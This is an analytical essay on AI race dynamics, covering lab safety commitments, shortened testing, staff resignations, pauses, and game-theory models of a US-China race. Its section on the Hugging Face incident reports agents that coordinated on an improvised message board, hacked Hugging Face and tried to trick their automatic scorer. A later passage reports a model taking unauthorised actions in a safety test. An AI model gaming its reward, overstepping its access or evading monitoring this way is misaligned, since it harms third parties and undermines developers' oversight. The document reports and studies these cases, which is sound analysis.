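| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
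| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The first promise resembles the leader's behavior in the 2013 model with public information, where the leader is as careful as its lead allows. The second matches how a developer would behave in a trust dilemma, holding back if the others do. The last row is the situation that worries people most, and Anthropic has left itself free to decide what to do when it comes, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

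Anthropic also lists, side by side, what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do at each level of capability. Once AI can automate AI research, it thinks every developer should be able to argue that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, and outside review of its risk reports, but the company does not guarantee that it will meet the industry-wide standard. The difference between the two columns roughly indicates how much safety Anthropic thinks it might have to give up because other companies would not match it.

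The rewrite also added requirements for Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, set public safety goals, and grade itself against them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless believe the company broke its commitments. They have a point, since a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. But nobody has shown that Anthropic did less safety work as a result, and a few months later it paused some training even though the old promise no longer required it to.

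### Shorter tests

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing and described OpenAI as under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after these reports.

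OpenAI's testing is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because the company had no close competitor in language models while it was testing GPT-4 and had several by 2025. But other things had changed too. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and automation can save time without making tests worse. It was also releasing models more often, and a model that differs little from the last one may need less testing.

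The reports are good evidence that testing became shorter and that some of the people involved thought it had become less thorough. Competition is a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't distinguish its effect from that of other possible causes.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI had left some safety work undone. OpenAI was testing its models on a set of computer security problems, a few of which may have been impossible to solve. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its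 own agents were responsible.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within hours, the agents worked out how to cheat, then considered the risk that the automatic scorer would fail them for it. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI also reported that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a potentially impossible task. Researchers call this kind of behavior reward hacking, which means getting the reward in a way the developer never intended.

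OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains why nobody stopped the agents for so long. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended the monitoring to all training and testing with tools for its strongest models. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

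A company in a race has an obvious reason to save that 20%. But OpenAI may also have misjudged where the danger lay, and a company without rivals could have made the same mistake just as easily. The outside investigation can't show whether competition was the reason, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

METR wants deeper investigations in future, which, according to The Decoder, would try to trace misbehavior back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. These investigations would still examine only models and training. Competition may have been one reason OpenAI left some runs unmonitored, but this has not been established. To find out, someone would have to ask its managers why they did it and read what they wrote at the time.

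### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four months after joining. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any other winner to be less responsible.

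In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he gave up a good deal of money to say this. He still had shares in OpenAI.

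Two senior Anthropic researchers replied in public and largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That would explain why they build AI at all, but a company with those motives could still test it thoroughly. In August, Anthropic had held that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

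David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches. After leaving, he argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, and thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

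Robinson was in a good position to know whether haste was affecting safety work. The cause of the haste is less clear. Rivals' launches presumably contributed, but Robinson also wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). A company that has done well that way might keep working that way even without rivals.

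### Companies that held back

If competition always beat caution, companies in a close race would give up nothing for safety. Several of them gave up something in 2026.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up some revenue by doing this, but it didn't have to slow its AI development, because its own researchers could still use the model.

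A developer that pauses training loses time, which matters more in a race. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It announced this days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI had no assurance that its closest rival would do the same.

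At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused, stopping the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

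At least two leading companies slowed down during a close race without an agreement. But both pauses were partial and followed accidents. They were also short compared with the usual lead of a few months, so neither company risked much of its position. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its newest, Astra, on 28 August, ten days after announcing its pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns that were predictable and that others could verify.

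Astra also tested OpenAI's promise about "critical" dangers. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened security and paused much of the work on Astra until that work met the new standard. Astra was publicly available by early September. The release is consistent with the promise if the new safeguards were strong enough, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

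The companies' motives were mixed, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look responsible. A reputation for safety can also help a company compete. In November, Anthropic announced another delay of at least six weeks to its next model, and this time said that no incident had prompted it.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability instead of time. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The sacrifice was modest, since the previous model had scored 33% and Moonshot kept more than four fifths of the improvement. But Moonshot was then trying to catch up with American companies, and some of the models of racing suggest that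 a developer in that position would give up nothing.

### Games and experiments

Researchers have also studied AI races through simulation games, where they can watch every decision. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments and AI companies of the near future. They decide what to develop and how to deal with one another, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams often made international agreements but had trouble maintaining them.

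The 43 games show how a race might unfold, and they probably teach the players a lot. They are weaker evidence about cause and effect because the findings are what facilitators noticed, the game's designers gave the teams reasons to race, and there were no comparison games in which similar players faced no rivals.

Psychologists and economists have made that comparison, though not for AI. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They picked 45 of the designs at random and assigned 18,123 participants to them. On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect varied a lot between designs, so any single experiment of this kind is weak evidence about competition in general.

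That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the laboratory game in which volunteers took more risks when they were behind. The game has the right structure, because its players trade safety for speed. But it shows the effect of falling behind in a race, which is different from the effect of being in one. The volunteers also had far less to lose than a company does, and no safety team, regulator or reputation to restrain them.

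*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five language models in a related game. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models escalated conflicts, and the copies tended to get into arms races with each other. On rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. These decisions are very different from a company's decision about how thoroughly to test a product. The models are also several generations old, and they may have been imitating the many books and articles about arms races in their training data.

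### The missing comparison

The best evidence would be a record of how the same company behaved when its rivals were close and when they were far behind. For each model, it would include how long the company spent testing, how much computing power it gave to safety work, and which problems it knew about at launch. If competition were reducing safety work, testing should get shorter when a rival was about to release something and longer when the company was well ahead. Developers hold most of this information and publish little of it. OpenAI has published an estimate of the cost of monitoring, but only for the period after the accident.

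Such a record would still be hard to interpret, because models have become more capable as competition has increased. More capable models need more safety work, so a company could spend more on safety every year and still fall further short of what it would have done without rivals. Testing methods have also improved, which pushes spending down.

The public evidence is also skewed. Companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose their shortcuts. People who resign in protest talk about the shortcuts, while colleagues who think the work is careful enough have little reason to say so publicly. An investigator with access to a company's records could correct for some of this by listing every launch and checking whether anyone had wanted more time and, if they didn't get it, why.

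## Is racing the rational choice for two rival states?

If the American government became certain that China would not try to build superintelligence, it might stop trying too, or it might use the opportunity to pull ahead. In a trust dilemma, each government would stop once it was sure the other would, so they can escape the race by reassuring each other. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each government would still try to pull ahead.

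### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses the building of nuclear weapons as an example. Weapons cost a state 1 to build, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. State A's payoff comes first in each cell:

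| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both build and each gets −1, when each could have had 0 if neither had built. A promise not to build wouldn't prevent this, because each state would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it. If the game is played only once, the race can be stopped only by outside enforcement, with a penalty for building that is larger than the gain.

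The trust dilemma's other name, the stag hunt, comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives these typical payoffs:

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
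| **A hunts a rabbit** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both hunters to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. A hunter who is sure his partner will hunt the stag doesn't need to be threatened into doing the same, since he would only lose by leaving. With these payoffs, a hunter should go after the stag if he thinks it more likely than not that the other will.

### A worked example

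The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equally capable states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth V = 1 to a state, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is a loss of D = 10 for each. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one state races alone, the probability of catastrophe is q. If both race, the probability is p, which is higher because competitors take less care.

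A state that races alone gets (1 − q)V − qD on average. This beats the 0 it would get from mutual restraint only if

(1 − q)V > qD,

which means that q has to be below 1/11, or about 9%.

If the rival is already racing, a state that holds back gets −(1 − q)V − qD, because it loses even if the rival's AI works. If it joins the race, each state is equally likely to win, so winning and losing cancel out on average and it gets −pD. Joining therefore pays if

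(p − q)D < (1 − q)V.

The left side is the extra danger that a second racer brings, and the right side is what it gains by having an even chance of winning. Three pairs of probabilities give three different games:

| Average payoff to a state if | q = 5%, p = 10% | q = 15%, p = 20% | q = 15%, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| it races alone | 0.45 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| only its rival races | −1.45 | −2.35 | −2.35 |
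| both race | −1.00 | −2.00 | −3.00 |

With q at 5% and p at 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gains 0.45 by racing whether or not its rival races, so a penalty for racing would have to exceed 0.45 to deter it.

With q at 15% and p at 20%, the race is a trust dilemma. A state now does 0.65 worse by racing than by holding back if its rival holds back, but 0.35 better by racing if its rival races. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that its rival will too.

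When q is 15% and p is 30%, a second racer adds so much danger that each state would hold back even if it knew the other was racing. Restraint is therefore the dominant strategy, and neither state races.

The winner's prize and the harm from a catastrophe are the same in all three columns. Two governments could value winning equally and still be in different games because their estimates of the risk differ by a few percentage points.

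### How dangerous does racing have to be?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear deterrence offers no model for restraint in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but to someone who fears superintelligence, building it is the same as using it. The post quotes Ash's conclusion that deterrence couldn't work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%".

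The post's threshold is V/(V + D), the same as for racing alone in the worked example. It is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. By the post's reasoning, the heads of American AI companies should therefore think that incentives don't rule out an agreement with China. But Amodei's and Musk's estimates are for AI in general, and a government would need to know how much of that danger a pause would remove.

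Readers of the post questioned the ratio. One pointed out that winning might mean shaping the whole future by one's own values, which some people could consider as good as doom is bad. The same reader added that getting superintelligence soon might let a person in power live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought like that would accept a much larger risk than most citizens would.

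People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if these beliefs are true, racing is dangerous even for the winner. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it succeeded. If the developers lost control of the AI, they would face something stronger than any army. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

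Katzke and Futerman do not put a number on these dangers, and they go too far in suggesting that any "non-negligible" probability is enough. In the worked example, 5% is not negligible, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Their case depends more on what states want. A state that wants only to survive gains little by dominating a rival that would have left it alone. Suppose it values winning at 0.1 and considers extinction no worse than defeat, counting both as −1. It should refuse to race alone if the risk of catastrophe is above 9%. If it valued winning at 1, it would accept a risk of up to 50%. Their conclusion therefore holds up well for states that fear losing, but much less well for states that want to dominate.

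### A faster pace or a slower one

Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when it describes the AI race.

In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects precautions. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

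Suppose both are at the baseline and one considers accelerating. Its chance of being first would rise from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than that, the game is a trust dilemma, which RAND calls a coordination game. The report therefore has two results, though its title describes only one. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, for example, the dividing line is at c = 2.4. Since x can't be less than zero, the left side can never be more than half of A − B. If c is larger than this, the game is a trust dilemma no matter how much speed a country gains by being careless.

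Abraham and colleagues also had the countries choose again each round and earn income until AGI arrived. This can make restraint harder or easier. A country that earns more by accelerating may do so even if the danger outweighs the value of being first, especially if AGI is far off and the income will keep coming. But each country can also threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. When AGI is probably many rounds away and both earn more under mutual restraint than in a mutual race, this threat can keep both from accelerating, even in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works less well if AGI might arrive in the next round, because there may be no time to carry it out, and it works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

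### Does a shared danger deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe would not make states more careful. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and each state is deciding when to deploy its AI. The winner takes nearly everything, but a misaligned AI ruins both states, whichever of them built it. A state therefore faces the same potential ruin whether it or its rival deploys first, so only the prize affects its choice.

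Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational states deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off for it. The range grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the expected payoff from deployment falls while the states' behavior stays the same. Tan also expects that small disasters won't deter any state, because they don't reduce the prize for winning the race.

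The harm from ruin also cancels out in the worked example if p and q are equal. The left side of the second condition is then zero, so racing is always the better response to a rival that races, however large D is. The same thing happens in RAND's model, where both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one of them accelerates. But RAND's model also includes a choice that Tan leaves out, where neither country has started yet. If neither does, both avoid the harm, so a larger danger makes holding back more attractive.

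Tan's conclusion also requires that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In the race models of Armstrong and others, a second racer does add danger, because each team takes less care when another is close. If a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 30%, as in the last column of the worked example, staying out becomes the better choice once D is above about 5.7. Tan's argument therefore applies much better to the last weeks of a race, when a rival is about to deploy a system and nobody can still change its risks, than to two governments deciding whether to start racing.

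*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND analysis, also finds that catastrophic risk can favor cooperation. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other's progress. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that threaten both countries and build up over time.

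### How much trust is enough?

A state that wants only safety may still race out of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. The government also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the AI. An agreement that lowered the chance of China going ahead to less than 10% would reverse the decision, even if China could still cheat.

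A state in a trust dilemma is always better off holding back once it is confident enough, even if not certain, that its rival will do the same. This is a good reason not to demand perfect verification. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the confidence needed is only 11% after correcting two swapped entries in their payoff table.

The confidence a state needs can also be very high. In the worked example, it is 35% if q is 15% and p is 20%, but rises to 80% if q is 10% and p is 15%, although the game is still a trust dilemma. In the second case, racing alone is only slightly worse than mutual restraint, so even a small fear of being left behind outweighs the difference.

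The LessWrong post correctly points out that a worse defeat can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that races alone won't be defeated. But a worse defeat does raise the confidence a state needs before it will hold back. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, the state that needed 35% confidence needs 77%. People who expect defeat to be permanent can reasonably ask for much stronger assurances, even if they agree with others about everything else.

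Katzke and Futerman think that to cooperate, two states might need to do little more than convince each other that they are rational, since neither would then have a reason to cheat. But in a trust dilemma it is also rational for a state to race if it expects the other to race, so two rational states can get stuck in a race because each correctly expects the other to race.

Whether slowing down benefits the leader in a race can depend on what its rival does later. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, using a model they wrote for companies but think might apply to the United States and China. The leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe permanently. If the rival races anyway, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety, and its profits are worth about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

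### When one state is ahead

The United States and China are not equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, takes this into account. Its model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. The winner gets 1 and a loser that survives gets 1 − W.
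- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. It can be larger than the value of winning.
- Uncertainty, σ, covers how hard superintelligence is to build, and so how much luck affects the result.

Each state either races, which makes it faster but gives its AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, or pauses, which removes the danger. Depending on the variables, the states find themselves in one of four strategic "worlds". Roussel and colleagues call them Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. For W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give these ranges for C:

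| World | What the states do | Equal states (Δ = 0) | Clear leader (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

If W is 1 and C is 3, the gap between losing and catastrophe is three times the gap between winning and losing. Equal states are in a trust dilemma over a wide range of values, including many that seem reasonable for the loss of human control.

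A lead changes this. The leader in the last column has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, so it has little to gain from extra speed. The laggard's chance is 12%, but it rises to 38% if the laggard races while the leader pauses, and the laggard may think that gain worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. It would then be racing to improve its chance of winning, not because it mistrusts the leader, so it would race even if it could verify the leader's pause perfectly.

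A smaller prize would help. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, the laggard stops gambling when C reaches 2.2 instead of 3.6. Between equal states, the trust dilemma begins at 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty also helps, just as less decisive races are usually safer in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

The laggard's gamble is not always a disaster in models where the states can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard also races while the leader waits, but once it catches up, both slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, so the laggard cannot stop racing later.

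The 15% is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction in those surveys is often around 5%, but estimates for a broader set of catastrophes are higher. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the trust dilemma between equal states would run from 2.9 to 5.2. It would start later, because racing is safer, and end sooner, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

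### A pause in which somebody still wins

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium, but the "pause" in their formulas is slower development with complete safety. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and gets the full value of winning, without any danger. RAND's baseline strategy is also slower development, since one of the two countries always ends up with AGI.

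A lasting moratorium would be different, because neither state would win. Suppose each state values the present situation at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. If its rival has stopped, a state that races alone is certain to finish first, and it gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average. This is worse than 0.5 only if C is above 2.3. For equal states in the model, the corresponding threshold is 1.6. A halt is therefore harder to sustain than the paper's formulas imply, but not hopeless.

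The comparison would shift the other way if slow development were still dangerous, but neither this model nor the 2013 one includes that possibility. As it stands, the model supports an agreement to develop AI slowly more strongly than it supports an agreement not to develop it.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

Governments decide whether to race based on the risk they perceive. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper by Roussel and colleagues, accepts that the major powers' spending and rhetoric suggest they still expect racing to do more good than harm. The paper's case that this is changing rests on public opinion, expert statements, and government action such as the founding of AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it shows that many people became more worried, but not that those who would decide whether to race did. The Trump administration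 has since declared that it will "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes.

A race will also start if only one of the two governments thinks the risk is small. Suppose that in the worked example one state believes the numbers in the first column and the other believes those in the second. The first races whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that the first will race, so it races too. Inspections won't stop this race, because the first state has no wish to hold back. Someone would have to persuade that state that the danger is greater than it thinks, or make racing less attractive.

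Each rival state has a reason to discount the other's warnings about AI, because each benefits if the other is frightened into stopping, whether or not the danger is real. Evidence that both can check for themselves, such as an accident or an experiment that either side's scientists can repeat, should be more convincing.

People in a race may also pay less attention to the risk than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 338 volunteers play a race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players did tend to choose the unsafe move after their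 opponent had done so.

The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the finding about opponents, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game had no shared catastrophe. But players who copy each other's recklessness behave much as states would in a trust dilemma. If governments do the same, their early actions could matter more than their estimates of the odds. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If governments do copy each other, an American sprint might cause China to start racing.

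## What is the case for trying to win, and how strong is it?

How much risk a government should accept in a race depends on what it would gain by winning and lose by coming second. Many influential Americans think nearly everything is at stake. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Donald Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also expected winning to help with the risks and blamed the warnings about them on unnamed "negative forces".

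The case for trying to win combines four claims. The first to build superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It matters which government or company gets there first. Rivals will keep developing AI whatever America does. And delay means losing lives that AI could save and wealth it could create.

A government would have little reason to race if the winner couldn't dominate, if it made no difference who won, or if nobody else was trying to win. Any losses from delay would be a separate reason to hurry, because they would matter even to a developer without rivals.

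### Would the winner dominate?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the winner of the AI race to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

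*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, America's lead, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months, would be worth roughly 5 to 10 years of ordinary progress. That would be a big military advantage, but much smaller than the coalition's over Iraq in the Gulf War, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To match the coalition's advantage, America's lead would have to grow, perhaps through recursive self-improvement.

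Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the leader's advantage would grow enough. If AI advances through numbered levels, an AI at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need a wide gap. People who want to race tend to assume instead that at some level an AI could defeat anyone who had a weaker one. A wide gap is also hard to keep open, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs.

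A follower can also catch up by stealing the leader's models. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most experts in 2025 put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level keeps out a determined and well-resourced state. Others, including the policy researcher Helen Toner, also expect espionage to erode any lead. It probably wouldn't erode all of it, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and America has more of them than China.

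Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. To dominate China, the United States would have to stop it from retaliating. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could do this by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defence that let nothing through. Rendall and his co-authors report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. One reason to agree with him is that no sane government would attack if even a few warheads would still get through in response. But nobody knows what superintelligence could invent, and Rendall and his co-authors suggest that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

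Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to impose your will on it. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed to get the governments it wanted. The few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. The island is a weak example, since nobody has much to gain by conquering it, but the wars suggest that even a state that could destroy its rival might not be able to govern it, at least not without more sacrifice than its own citizens would tolerate.

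A decisive advantage also requires that somebody controls the AI. Very fast recursive self-improvement is the most plausible way to open up a huge lead, so it offers the winner the most. But it is also when people are most likely to lose control of the AI, in which case there might be no human winner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of these points conclusive. Companies might improve their security, for example, perhaps with AI's help. Lasting domination by whoever finishes first looks less likely than Aschenbrenner suggests, but still likely enough that a government couldn't ignore it.

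### Does AI have a finish line?

A race needs a point at which somebody has won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that countries compete over economic growth, but nobody calls it a GDP race. They think a decisive advantage is the only plausible finish line in AI. Without a decisive advantage to win, AI would be the kind of perpetual race that Askell and colleagues described, in which coming second is much less frightening.

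A lead can be worth having even if it isn't decisive. Mateusz considers a United States that could win a war against China only with heavy losses, or that could drive a harder bargain in negotiations without being able to dictate the terms. These benefits are real, but they are typical of a lead in an important technology, and governments don't usually accept a risk of human extinction to get them.

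He thinks the worst result might come if two governments race for a decisive advantage that turns out not to exist. They could end up in something like the Cold War, better armed than before but still unable to defeat each other.

### Three dangers in trying to win

Rendall and his co-authors think a race would put the United States at risk of being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of AI.

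At most one side can win, and it might be China. If an American sprint caused China to sprint too, and China won, the United States would have brought about the outcome it was racing to prevent.

Katzke and Futerman also warned that a rival might attack before the project succeeded. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars. Rendall and his co-authors are not sure that this would happen with AI. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over computer research. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis to start, because China claims it and it makes a large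 share of the world's advanced chips.

A race could also make war through accident or miscalculation more likely. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a state falling behind might be tempted to let AI control its nuclear launches. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the argument from decisive advantage. The more convincing the argument is, the more reason China has to strike before it is too late. If the argument isn't convincing, war is less likely, but there is also less to gain from winning the race.

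*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who think that way about AI would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it to avoid falling behind.

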